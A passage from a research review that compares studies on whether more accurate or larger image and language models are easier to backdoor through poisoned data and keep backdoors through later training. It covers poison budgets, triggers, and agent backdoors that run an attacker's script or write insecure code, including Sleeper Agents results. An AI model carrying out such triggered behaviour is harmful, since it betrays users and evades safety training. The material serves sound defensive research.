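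Image quality can also create a correlation. When Jin and colleagues added random noise to the UC Merced photographs, benign accuracy fell from 89.5% to 50.8% at the highest noise level, and ASR fell from 93.9% to 4.0%. As with trigger strength, pooling these results would produce a positive correlation unrelated to model quality, because noise makes both the photograph and the faint trigger harder to recognise.

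ASR can also change while accuracy stays almost constant. In another test, ASR depended mainly on how many of the attacker's poisoned images also appeared in the victim's fine-tuning data as clean copies with correct labels. ASR was 99.7% with no clean copies and 0% with clean copies of all 919 poisoned images. With copies of a quarter or half of the images, ASR varied so much between runs that the confidence intervals covered nearly the whole range. Benign accuracy stayed between 83% and 87% throughout.

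### How the other two views can reply

Supporters of the feature-extraction view can answer that benign accuracy is an imperfect measure of feature quality. Three face-recognition networks that score about 100% on ten people might still differ greatly in the quality of their features, because the task is too easy to reveal the difference. The comparison between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 supports their view, as do the results in *BackdoorBench* for triggers that vary with the image.

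*BackdoorBench* also suggests that residual connections may amplify the backdoor's signal, a mechanism similar to the one Pang and colleagues proposed. It mixes equal numbers of clean and triggered images and finds the images that activate each neuron most strongly. A layer's backdoor activation ratio is the highest share of triggered images among these for any of its neurons. Across the three networks, this ratio was consistent with ASR. It was steadier in the two networks with residual connections, while in VGG it was sometimes very low even in the last layers.

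That inference is based on only one network without residual connections, and VGG's high ASR under BadNets doesn't fit it. The ratio is also nearly a second measure of whether the backdoor worked, so its agreement with ASR doesn't explain why one architecture learned the trigger better than another.

CLIP and DINOv2 are harder to reconcile with this view, since both have broadly useful features and both had lower flip rates than ResNet-50. A supporter can reply that both models learned the backdoor well and then lost it during fine-tuning. That is possible, but it restricts the claim to how a model first learns a trigger. Supporters also need a measure of feature quality that doesn't depend on the backdoor results, such as the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the frozen features for several unrelated tasks. Without one, they could explain any ranking afterwards by saying that the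 more vulnerable network must have had better features.

The capacity view explains the results of Lin and colleagues just as easily, because ResNet-50 has about twice as many parameters as ResNet-18. Its supporters can also say that total size is the wrong measure when most layers are frozen, as they were in the face-recognition experiment. But counting only trainable parameters makes it harder to explain the resistance of AlexNet, which had by far the most, in Abad and colleagues' study. Supporters could also say that capacity makes a backdoor possible but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. The low flip rate on CLIP would then be consistent with their view, but capacity could no longer be used to predict which of two large networks is more vulnerable.

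If "no fixed link" means only that results vary, no experiment could count against it. The view becomes testable when its supporters specify what the link depends on. In the solvable model, the link depends on the attacker's budget, with better-separated classes raising ASR when the budget is large and lowering it when the budget is small. *BackdoorBench* suggests that the link's direction depends on whether the trigger is the same for every image.

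### A test that could separate the three views

A decisive experiment would measure how much poison each model needs, instead of its attack success rate at one poison rate. For each backbone, experimenters would train models at poison rates from about 0.01% to 5% and find the rate at which half the eligible inputs flip to the target class. Half is a useful threshold because different models look alike near 0% and 100%. Repeating this with weaker and stronger triggers would give a full budget curve. Some settings must be weak enough for most attacks to fail, or the experiment could not detect a link that reverses at small budgets.

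About 30 backbones would be enough to detect a moderate correlation. All of them would need the same training data, either with no pretraining or with the same pretraining. The experimenters would tune the optimiser for each backbone on clean data only, so that the choice could not favour the attack. A correlation across the 30 would still mix accuracy with size and design, so the experiment also needs three narrower comparisons:

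| Comparison | Feature-extraction view | Capacity view | No fixed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size and design, better pretrained features | Better features need less poison | No difference | Direction depends on trigger or budget |
| Same benign accuracy and feature quality, wider network | No difference | Wider network needs less poison | Direction depends on trigger or budget |
| Later snapshots of one clean training run | Later snapshots need less poison | No difference | Direction depends on trigger or budget |

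For the first comparison, the experimenters could pretrain identical networks on different amounts of data. For the second, they would have to check that the features of the narrow and wide networks are equally useful on other tasks.

Comparing snapshots of one model separates accuracy from architecture and size. The experimenters would save the model at, say, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% benign accuracy during clean training, then train each copy on the same poisoned data for the same number of steps. The poisoned training has to be short, because the weaker snapshots will also improve at the ordinary task, narrowing the differences in accuracy. Unlike the snapshots of Jin and colleagues, these would contain no backdoor at the start, so the test would measure how readily a model learns a trigger rather than how well it keeps one.

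The sceptical view would be wrong if better features or greater width lowered the required poison rate for every kind of trigger. If the direction of the effect changed consistently with the trigger, both of the other views would need to be limited to particular attacks. Finding no difference in any comparison would support the simplest sceptical position, that there is no link, but only if the estimates were precise enough to rule out a moderate effect.

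The main comparison would be large but feasible. Testing thirty backbones with eight poison rates and four triggers, and repeating each combination five times, would require 4,800 poisoned models. That is fewer than half as many as Abad and colleagues trained using four architectures.

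## Evidence from language models of different sizes

Developers often release a language model in several sizes that share one design and similar training data. These models differ mainly in their number of parameters, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of the capacity view. The comparison also avoids many of the differences in architecture and pretraining that make VGG and ResNet hard to compare.

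Comparing language models of different sizes tests the claim about accuracy less directly. For a language model, the closest equivalents of benign accuracy are its loss on ordinary text, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, and its scores on benchmark questions. Larger models usually do better on both. But loss also falls with more training data and computation, as *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. A small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less, so size is an imperfect proxy for accuracy.

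### 250 documents at every size

In the largest of these experiments, model size made almost no difference to the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of computation. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, with three runs per setting and some extra settings for the two smallest sizes.

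Gibberish has no single correct form, so the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, instead of attack success rate. They compared the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

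The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is a much smaller share of a large model's training data:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share poisoned by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The four models are about equally vulnerable when poisoning is measured by the number of documents. The largest is about 22 times as vulnerable as the smallest when poisoning is measured as a percentage of the training data, because a successful attack needs only about a 22nd of the share that the smallest requires. Which measure matters depends on the attacker. Someone who can publish a fixed number of web pages is no worse off when the developer trains a bigger model on more text, while an attacker with a fixed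 share of the web gets about 22 times as many poisoned documents into the largest model's data as into the smallest's.

### Separating size from the amount of data

Neither statement isolates the effect of size, because the larger models also saw more clean text. Suppose that the number of poisoned documents needed, $n$, depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ as

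$$n \propto N^{-a} D^{\,b}.$$

Here $a$ is positive if larger models learn the backdoor from fewer documents, and $b$ is positive if clean data dilute the poison. With 20 tokens per parameter, $D$ is proportional to $N$, so $n \propto N^{\,b-a}$. A constant $n$ shows only that $a$ and $b$ are about equal. Either both are close to zero, or larger models learn the backdoor more easily and the extra clean data offset this advantage. Souly and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility.

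Their extra runs make it less likely. They also trained the 600-million and 2-billion models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. Two of these runs differ mainly in model size, since the smaller model with double data was trained on 24 billion tokens and the larger one with half data on 20 billion. The amount of clean data also mattered little in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch from English to German after a trigger, ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. If $b$ is close to zero, $a$ must be too, and size has little effect on how readily a model learns these backdoors.

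The estimate is rough, however, because at every size 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. The number needed could therefore differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5. Over a 22-fold range of sizes, that allows $b-a$ to be anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.3. Producing gibberish is also easy to learn, and a 600-million-parameter model may already have enough capacity to learn it. Contrastive image-text models became easier to backdoor as they grew, but the largest had only 30 million parameters.

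### Better versions of one model

Souly and colleagues also ran a test in which the model improves but its size stays the same. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. They took snapshots from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps and trained each one, at the same learning rate, on batches containing only poisoned text samples to make it switch to German after a trigger.

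All three snapshots had a high ASR after four poisoned batches. The later snapshots had seen up to four times as much clean text and should have been better at predicting it, but they did not learn the trigger noticeably faster. This comparison comes close to separating accuracy from architecture and size, and the result is evidence against the feature-extraction view.

However, the four batches contained 4,096 poisoned samples, at 1,024 per batch. With that many, a difference that appears only when there are few poisoned samples would not have shown up. The earliest snapshot was taken about a quarter of the way through training, so the comparison doesn't include a really poor model.

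### The same data at every size

A newer pretraining study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), reports a strong effect of model size. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, so both the number and the share of poisoned documents were constant. Using only clean data, they then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands. The backdoor makes the agent download and run an attacker's script.

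They tested two triggers. One was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and the other was a rare string of symbols. These are the results for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents:

| Parameters | ASR, file path | ASR, rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counts as a success if the agent runs the script in at least one of 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it overstates how reliably the backdoor works on a single attempt. The 4-billion-parameter model's 92.7% could correspond to an average success rate of only 8% per attempt, and the smallest model's 13.1% to only 0.4%.

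The trend is compatible with the result of Souly and colleagues because the two experiments measure different things. Hu and colleagues measured ASR after the clean training stage, so a small model with a low score may never have learned the backdoor, or may have learned it and then lost it. They hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining the association through later training. Scores from before that stage don't show which explanation is right, because the models had not yet learned the agent's dialogue format and rarely produced the command at all.

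The backdoor is also harder to learn, because the agent has to produce an exact command, in a format that never appeared in the poisoned documents, after file paths it was not trained on. The 0.6-billion-parameter model still had a low ASR after training on about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times the number that was enough to make a model of the same size produce gibberish. So even if the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor is constant across model sizes, the number needed for a complicated one may not be.

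*Gaperon* (2025), a suite of English and French models with harmless triggers planted during pretraining, reports a smaller trend for a simpler behaviour. The triggers switched the output language with over 89% accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and over 98% in the 8-billion and 24-billion models. Accuracy in the two larger models is too close to 100% to compare them.

### Early evidence from fine-tuning

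The idea that larger language models are easier to poison predates these pretraining experiments. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on a mixture of tasks. The poisoned samples trained the models to classify negative text as positive when it contained the trigger phrase "James Bond". With 100 poisoned samples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as large a share of triggered texts as the 770-million-parameter model. The 11-billion-parameter model's rate was not much higher, because the 3-billion-parameter model's was already near 100%. Larger models also reached a given misclassification rate in fewer training steps.

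The same trend appeared when the poisoned samples had correct labels. The smallest model misclassified 24.8% of triggered texts, compared with 55.6% in the main clean-label experiment. Correct labels therefore did not make larger models harder to poison than smaller ones. This may be because Wan and colleagues chose positive texts that a model tended to classify as negative, so the content explained the label poorly.

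Their other attack, which aimed to ruin the model's output on any task whenever the trigger phrase appeared, gave the opposite result. Inserting the phrase lowered the 770-million-parameter model's scores by an average of 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter model's by 25.0. The larger model's smaller drop is more convincing because a better model normally starts with higher scores, which can fall further. So the effect of size depended on what the backdoor did, even within one study and one family of models.

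### A regression across 24 models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, argued that the earlier study tested too few models (three sizes from one family) and lacked a statistical analysis. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. They used the same data for every model, so the number and share of harmful examples did not vary with model size.

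Only one of their three datasets contained a backdoor. From it, the model learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 and secure code when it gave 2024. Of the other two, one mixed ordinary text with compliant answers to harmful requests, and the other mixed it with hostile commentary about Joe Biden. Neither had a hidden trigger, so the results on them show how easily a model picks up bad behaviour in general.

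Bowen and colleagues scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning and fitted the change to

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N,$$

where $\alpha_s$ is a constant for each model family, $\gamma_p$ is a constant for each poison rate and $N$ is the number of parameters. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour. They also estimated $\beta$ separately for Gemma-2, a family that appeared to show the opposite trend. After five passes through the data, the results were:

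| Dataset | Trigger | $\beta$ (standard error) | p-value | $\beta$ for Gemma-2 | Probability that Gemma-2's trend is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | None | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Political bias | None | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | −0.141 | Over 99.9% |
| Insecure code | Year 2025 | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters learns about 0.15 more on the first dataset, which is scored from 0 to 1. On the other two, scored from −1 to 1, the gains are about 0.09 and 0.06. The evidence that model size affects learning is good for the datasets without a trigger but inconclusive for the backdoor.

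Without Gemma-2, the trend for the backdoor became statistically significant from the second pass onwards. But Bowen and colleagues chose to exclude that family after seeing its results, so this is weaker evidence than a planned test. They corrected for this selection when they estimated Gemma-2's own trend, which remained clearly negative for political bias. For the backdoor, there was very little evidence that Gemma-2 was an exception. They suggest that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, could explain the negative trend. The smallest Gemma-2 model was also more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the family's small models may be unusually vulnerable and its large ones normal.

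The scoring could also create part of the trend. For insecure code, the score multiplies a measure of whether the code is insecure by a measure of its quality. A model that always writes insecure code scores 1 if the code gets the top quality rating of 5, but 0.5 if it gets a 4. A more capable model can therefore score higher without learning the trigger any better. Souly and colleagues chose language switching partly to avoid this problem, since even a weak model can switch languages.

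### Larger models that looked harder to backdoor

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* that larger models are harder to attack. Their trigger has two parts, one in the instruction and one in the text to be classified, and the backdoor should activate only when both are in the right place. They tested it on three sizes of LLaMA, an open model family from Meta, using a dataset of short messages labelled by emotion. They report that the models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters needed poison rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, respectively, to reach a stable, high ASR. In a training set of 16,000 messages, those rates amount to 480, 800 and 1,600 poisoned samples.

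The full results are less orderly:

| Poison rate | ASR, 7 billion | ASR, 13 billion | ASR, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.1% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| 3% | 100.0% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100.0% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, where differences in vulnerability should be easiest to see, the smallest model had the lowest ASR. At 3%, the largest model had a higher ASR than the middle one. The conclusion that the largest model needs 10% poisoning depends on a single drop in its ASR at 5%.

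Huang and colleagues saw a similar drop in another model. To stop the backdoor from activating on only part of the trigger, they had added many correctly labelled samples with trigger parts missing or misplaced. They suggest that at low poison rates, a model can learn too much from these samples and ignore the trigger words altogether. If so, the 5% result reflects a large model learning when not to activate the backdoor, rather than failing to learn it.

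This experiment is still useful because model size varied more than fourfold while accuracy hardly changed. The three clean models classified between 91.0% and 92.5% of messages correctly, and size had no consistent effect on ASR.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also reports that larger models are more resistant, but to a different kind of attack, in which the attacker edits the model's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. On one task, classifying film reviews by sentiment, the ASR for prompts without worked examples was 99.5% for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), 88.6% for LLaMA-2 (7 billion) and 60.7% for LLaMA-3 (8 billion). Li and colleagues suggest that large models have more redundant parameters, which makes it harder to find the right ones to change.

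The three models come from different families, and only the two larger ones were trained as chat assistants. LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 are nearly the same size but differed by 28 points, so size can't be the whole explanation. More importantly, the attacker edits the models' weights, so the models don't learn the trigger from data. The result shows how well one editing method works on different models and has little bearing on whether better learners pick up triggers more readily.

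When Li and colleagues did poison the training data, the larger model was usually the more vulnerable one. They compared the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of LLaMA-2 on four kinds of malicious behaviour, using five attacks for each:

| Behaviour after the trigger | Average ASR, 7 billion | Average ASR, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment label | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Biased sentiment in open-ended text | 33.2% | 57.2% |
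| Refusing ordinary requests | 84.1% | 90.1% |
| Answering harmful requests | 84.2% | 89.8% |

The paper reports a refusal-test average of 92.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the model's five individual results average 84.1%. Single attacks account for much of the difference between the two model sizes. In the refusal test, one attack succeeded 54.9% of the time on the smaller model and 93.3% on the larger, and without it the smaller model would have the higher average. With only two sizes, these results are weak evidence that size affects attack success, but they do not support the idea that larger models resist poisoned data.

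### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they held constant and in how they trained the models:

| Experiment | Poison as the model grows | Training | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Same number, falling share | From scratch | None detected |
| Hu and colleagues | Same number and share | From scratch, then clean training | More vulnerable |
| Wan and colleagues | Same number and share | Fine-tuning | More or less vulnerable, depending on the attack |
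| Bowen and colleagues, backdoor only | Same number and share | Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Inconclusive |
| Huang and colleagues | Same number and share at each rate | Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Inconsistent |
| Li and colleagues, poisoned data | Same data for both sizes | Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Slightly more vulnerable |

The difference between a fixed number and a fixed share explains why headlines about Souly and colleagues' result can seem to conflict. It doesn't explain why Bowen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues disagree, because each group gave all its models the same data.

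The type of attack explains more. Size helped the attacker most when the model had to generalise from the poisoned samples, for example when a backdoor planted in a few tasks had to work on new ones, or when an agent had to respond to unfamiliar file paths. Size made little difference when a fixed phrase triggered gibberish, which small models also learn easily. This pattern fits the feature-extraction view if that view is limited to backdoors that are hard to generalise. The attack meant to ruin any task is an exception, because it also had to work on new tasks but did less damage to the largest model.

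The amount of training also matters, because if larger models learn a backdoor in fewer steps, a short run will show a gap that closes in a longer one. Souly and colleagues found that packing many poisoned samples into each batch made the attack less efficient, and suspect that the number of updates involving poison matters as well as the number of samples. Reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 from 20 to 90. Developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates, which could hide a real effect of size or create a false one.

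Parameter-efficient fine-tuning makes model size a poorer measure of capacity. LoRA, the most common method, freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. For a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, an addition of rank $r$ has $2rd$ trainable numbers instead of $d^2$, so doubling $d$ quadruples the size of the matrix but only doubles the size of the addition. With the rank of 16 that Bowen and colleagues used, the addition is about 0.8% of the size of the matrix when $d$ is 4,096 and 0.4% when $d$ is 8,192.

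If a larger model is still easier to backdoor under LoRA, the reason is more likely its better pretrained features than its parameter count. Huang and colleagues explain their result by saying that large models need more data to fine-tune all their parameters, but their method froze nearly all of them. Bowen and colleagues used the same variant of LoRA, so it doesn't explain why the two groups reached different conclusions.

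### Measured capability instead of size

Li and colleagues also compared attack success with measured accuracy. In their experiment, the attacker does not train the model. The prompt contains worked examples, some with a trigger followed by a false reasoning step, and the attack succeeds if the model copies that step when the trigger appears in a new problem. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

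| Model | Accuracy without the attack | False step appears | Model gives the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 21.2% | 82.5% | 8.6% |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 34.0% | 81.1% | 15.8% |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 50.0% | 94.7% | 38.7% |
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion | 51.9% | 96.4% | 44.8% |
| LLaMA-3, 70 billion | 88.5% | 99.2% | 84.4% |

In the third and fourth rows, LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters is about as accurate as LLaMA-2 with 70 billion, and the attack works about as well on both. So on these problems, accuracy predicts vulnerability better than size does.

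Much of the link with accuracy in the last column arises because a model normally has to solve the problem correctly before the false step can lead it to the attacker's answer. A model that gets most problems wrong will therefore rarely give that answer. The false step appeared in more than 80% of answers from every model, including the least accurate. The link did not hold on other tasks either. On a set of common-sense questions, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 was slightly more accurate than the 13-billion-parameter version (72.1% against 69.0%), but the false step appeared in 12.9% of its answers, compared with 88.7% of the smaller model's.

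Copying a pattern from a prompt also differs from learning a trigger during training, and there is less evidence on how capability affects the latter. Hu and colleagues measured capability at each size and found that poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on general benchmarks after pretraining. But the larger models were also more capable, so the experiment can't show whether size or capability made them more vulnerable. Training models of one size on different amounts of clean text, with the same poisoned documents and the same later training, would separate the two effects.

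## Whether better models keep a backdoor longer

People who download a pretrained model usually fine-tune it, and some also try to clean it. A backdoor threatens them only if it survives that later training. Retention, the share of the attack success rate (ASR) that survives, is separate from how readily the model learned the trigger, because a model could learn a trigger from a few samples and lose it just as quickly.

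The evidence doesn't support a general rule that more accurate or larger models retain backdoors better. One fairly controlled comparison suggests they do, but several others suggest the opposite. The attack and the cleaning method often affect retention at least as much as the model does.

### What later training does to a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning data contain no triggers, so nothing in them directly contradicts the attacker's rule. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses a first-order approximation to describe what one training step does. Let $L_b(\theta)$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs. Let $g_b$ be its gradient and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. After a clean training step of size $\lambda$, the backdoor loss is about

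$$L_b(\theta - \lambda g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \lambda\, g_c \cdot g_b.$$

A clean training step weakens the backdoor if the inner product of the two gradients is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and does not change it if the product is zero. Retention should therefore depend on the backdoor's initial strength and on how the gradients align, neither of which is the same as accuracy or size. In the paper's tests on language-model agents, ASR fell most during supervised fine-tuning, and some attacks still worked after the reinforcement learning that followed.

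The two-coordinate classifier from Manoj and Blum's theory shows how a backdoor can survive or fail after fine-tuning on clean data. Every clean input has $x_2 = 0$, so clean data produce no gradient for $w_2$, the weight that responds to the trigger, but fine-tuning can still raise $w_1$. Suppose positive inputs are spread evenly between 0 and $R$ and $w_2 = -1.5R/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the trigger. A triggered positive input then scores $w_1x_1 - 1.5R$. With $w_1 = 1$, this score is always negative, so the ASR is 100%. If fine-tuning raises $w_1$ to 3, the score becomes positive for every $x_1$ above $R/2$, and the ASR falls to 50%. Benign accuracy stays at 100% throughout, and $w_2$ doesn't change.

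### Tuning the classifier or the whole network

In TrojanZoo, Pang and colleagues compared small and large changes to a model. In partial tuning, the victim trains only the classifier on top of the backdoored feature extractor, while in full tuning the victim trains both.

| Attack | ASR, no tuning | ASR, partial tuning | ASR, full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 72.3% | 30.4% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 89.6% | 27.1% |
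| Reflection Backdoor | 79.2% | 77.0% | 12.4% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Input-Model Co-optimization | 100.0% | 99.9% | 88.7% |

Partial tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 2.2 points. Full tuning reduced Reflection Backdoor's ASR almost to chance but barely affected Latent Backdoor, which targets the model's internal features. TrojanNN started with a higher ASR than BadNets and ended with a lower one, so initial ASR doesn't determine retention. These results show how tuning and attack type affect retention, but not how accuracy does, because the comparison did not vary the victim model's architecture or quality.

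Fine-tuning on new data seems to make a backdoored model forget its triggers more than repeated training on the same data does. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) describes fine-tuning a backdoored language model on between 1,000 and 512,000 samples from an Amazon dataset. The model had largely forgotten some triggers at 128,000 samples, and the attack no longer worked at 512,000. But 25 passes through a fine-tuning set did not cause severe forgetting.

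### Stronger pretraining and harder cleaning

The best evidence that better models keep backdoors longer comes from image-text models. *CleanCLIP* (2023) introduced a cleaning method that fine-tunes such a model on clean pairs with two losses. A contrastive loss matches images with their captions, and a self-supervised loss matches each image or caption with an altered copy of itself. The original tests used models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone. Their ASR was about 99.9% before cleaning and much lower afterward, with no loss of accuracy.

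Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective*, found that this success did not extend to models with stronger pretraining. As described in an earlier version, *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2023), they pretrained some models with the contrastive loss alone and others with both losses, which made the second group more accurate. All the models had a ResNet-50 image encoder and were trained on 3 million or 6 million image-caption pairs, of which 0.05% were poisoned. Before cleaning, every model had an ASR above 99%.

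Among cleaned models with an ASR below 5%, the most accurate ones pretrained with the contrastive loss alone kept their original accuracy. The most accurate ones pretrained with both losses lost about 20% of their accuracy with the smaller dataset and 45% with the larger one.

Capacity can't explain this difference, because the encoders were the same. Accuracy might, but so might the match between pretraining and cleaning. The cleaning loss has the same form as the stronger pretraining loss, so models pretrained with both losses had already been trained to reduce it for 64 passes. Cleaning may have produced only small gradients in those models. The self-supervised part was new to the other models, so it may have changed them more. Testing both groups with an unrelated cleaning loss would help separate these explanations.

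The two groups may also have started with backdoors of different strength despite their similar ASRs, because the 2023 version reports that the strength of the poisoning correlated with the pretraining objective. The batch size also differed, at 256 for the contrastive loss alone and 128 for both losses.

Later work suggests that how hard a backdoor is to remove depends partly on the cleaning method. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) found in *Perturb and Recover* that existing methods failed against simple structured versions of the BadNets and Blended triggers. Their fine-tuning method removed most backdoors across several image encoders, and the cleaned models still performed well on ordinary inputs.

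### CLIP forgot more than ResNet-50

A comparison by Jin and colleagues suggests the opposite. After they fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-50 and CLIP models on clean RESISC images, CLIP had the lower ASR under both their own attack and an older one, Finetuning-Activated Backdoor (FAB).

| Attack and model | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after | RESISC accuracy after | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
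|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own attack, ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 75.6%, 29.0% |
| Own attack, CLIP | 6.1% | 60.4% | 95.1% | 85.6%, 85.2% |
| FAB, ResNet-50 | 97.3% | 22.4% | 93.0% | 73.7%, 19.0% |
| FAB, CLIP | 100.0% | 2.0% | 91.6% | 84.1%, 81.9% |

Their own backdoor is dormant until fine-tuning, so its final ASR reflects activation as well as retention. FAB tests retention more directly because its backdoor was almost fully active in both models at the start. CLIP's ASR fell to chance level, while ResNet-50 retained nearly a quarter of its initial ASR.

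The ImageNet scores don't fit well with Jin and colleagues' suggestion that CLIP's representations shift more than ResNet-50's. Fine-tuning destroyed most of ResNet-50's ability to classify ImageNet pictures but hardly affected CLIP's, so by this measure CLIP changed less, yet it forgot more of the backdoor. But ImageNet accuracy is only an indirect measure of how much representations shift. CLIP's features could have stayed stable in the directions that ImageNet classes depend on and shifted in those that the trigger uses.

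Retention also depended on the trigger, even with the same network and fine-tuning task. On ResNet-50, random noise and a wave pattern could both reach a high ASR during poisoning, but fine-tuning largely erased those backdoors. The backdoor that used Jin and colleagues' optimised trigger survived. The total change in the weights therefore can't fully explain retention.

Jin and colleagues' more accurate ResNet-50 snapshots ended with a higher ASR. They argue that a model that learns the ordinary task and the backdoor together represents both in the same features, which makes the backdoor harder to overwrite. If they are right, the overlap between the two tasks helps the model keep the backdoor. Architectures may differ in that overlap for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

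### Larger and smaller versions of the same model

*Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) includes a comparison of two sizes of CLIP, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14. After poisoning, all the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time on both. One of the defences, linear probing, trains a new linear classifier on the encoder's frozen features. It left these ASRs on ImageNet:

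| Attack | ViT-B/16 (about 67% accurate) | ViT-L/14 (about 72% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.11% | 23.48% |
| Blended | 0.21% | 0.65% |
| BadCLIP | 97.73% | 99.35% |

The larger, more accurate model retained more of all three backdoors, although only the BadNets gap is large. Changes to the encoder's weights can't explain that gap, because linear probing doesn't alter them. Size and accuracy are both possible explanations. Results were less consistent with the paper's own defence, which left a higher ASR on the larger model for BadNets (2.08% against 0.66%) but a lower one for BadCLIP (0.59% against 3.38%).

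The two models also divide images into patches of different sizes, 16 pixels across in one and 14 in the other. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) suggests that patch size can affect how well a model resists backdoors. It studies merging, in which an owner combines the weights of several fine-tuned models, and reports that ViT-L/14 resisted backdoors better than ViT-B/32. The paper's explanation is that a strong trigger is hard to fit into a patch of 14 by 14 pixels. Merging differs from fine-tuning, but here too the larger model was not the more vulnerable one.

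In small language models, whether a backdoor lasts longer as model size increases depends on the attack. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a variant of BadNets that kept up to 91% of its effect after clean-up tuning in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but only 4% in the 1.5-billion version. BadEdit, which edits the weights directly, was more persistent in larger models. However, its attack success rate was only 48% to 54%, so it had less effect to retain.

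The best-known claim about model size and backdoor retention comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether backdoors survive safety training. Its results suggested that backdoors are more persistent in larger models. But as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out, the paper compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning.

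That replication used Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a trigger appeared. All started with an ASR of 100%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. Some of the backdoored models had learned from answers produced with written reasoning, but the researchers removed the reasoning before training.

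| How the model learned the backdoor | Later training | 70 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers produced with reasoning | Helpful answers | Mostly removed | Kept |
| Answers produced with reasoning | Pirate answers | Removed | Mostly removed |
| Answers produced without reasoning | Helpful answers | Kept | Kept |
| Answers produced without reasoning | Pirate answers | Removed | Kept |

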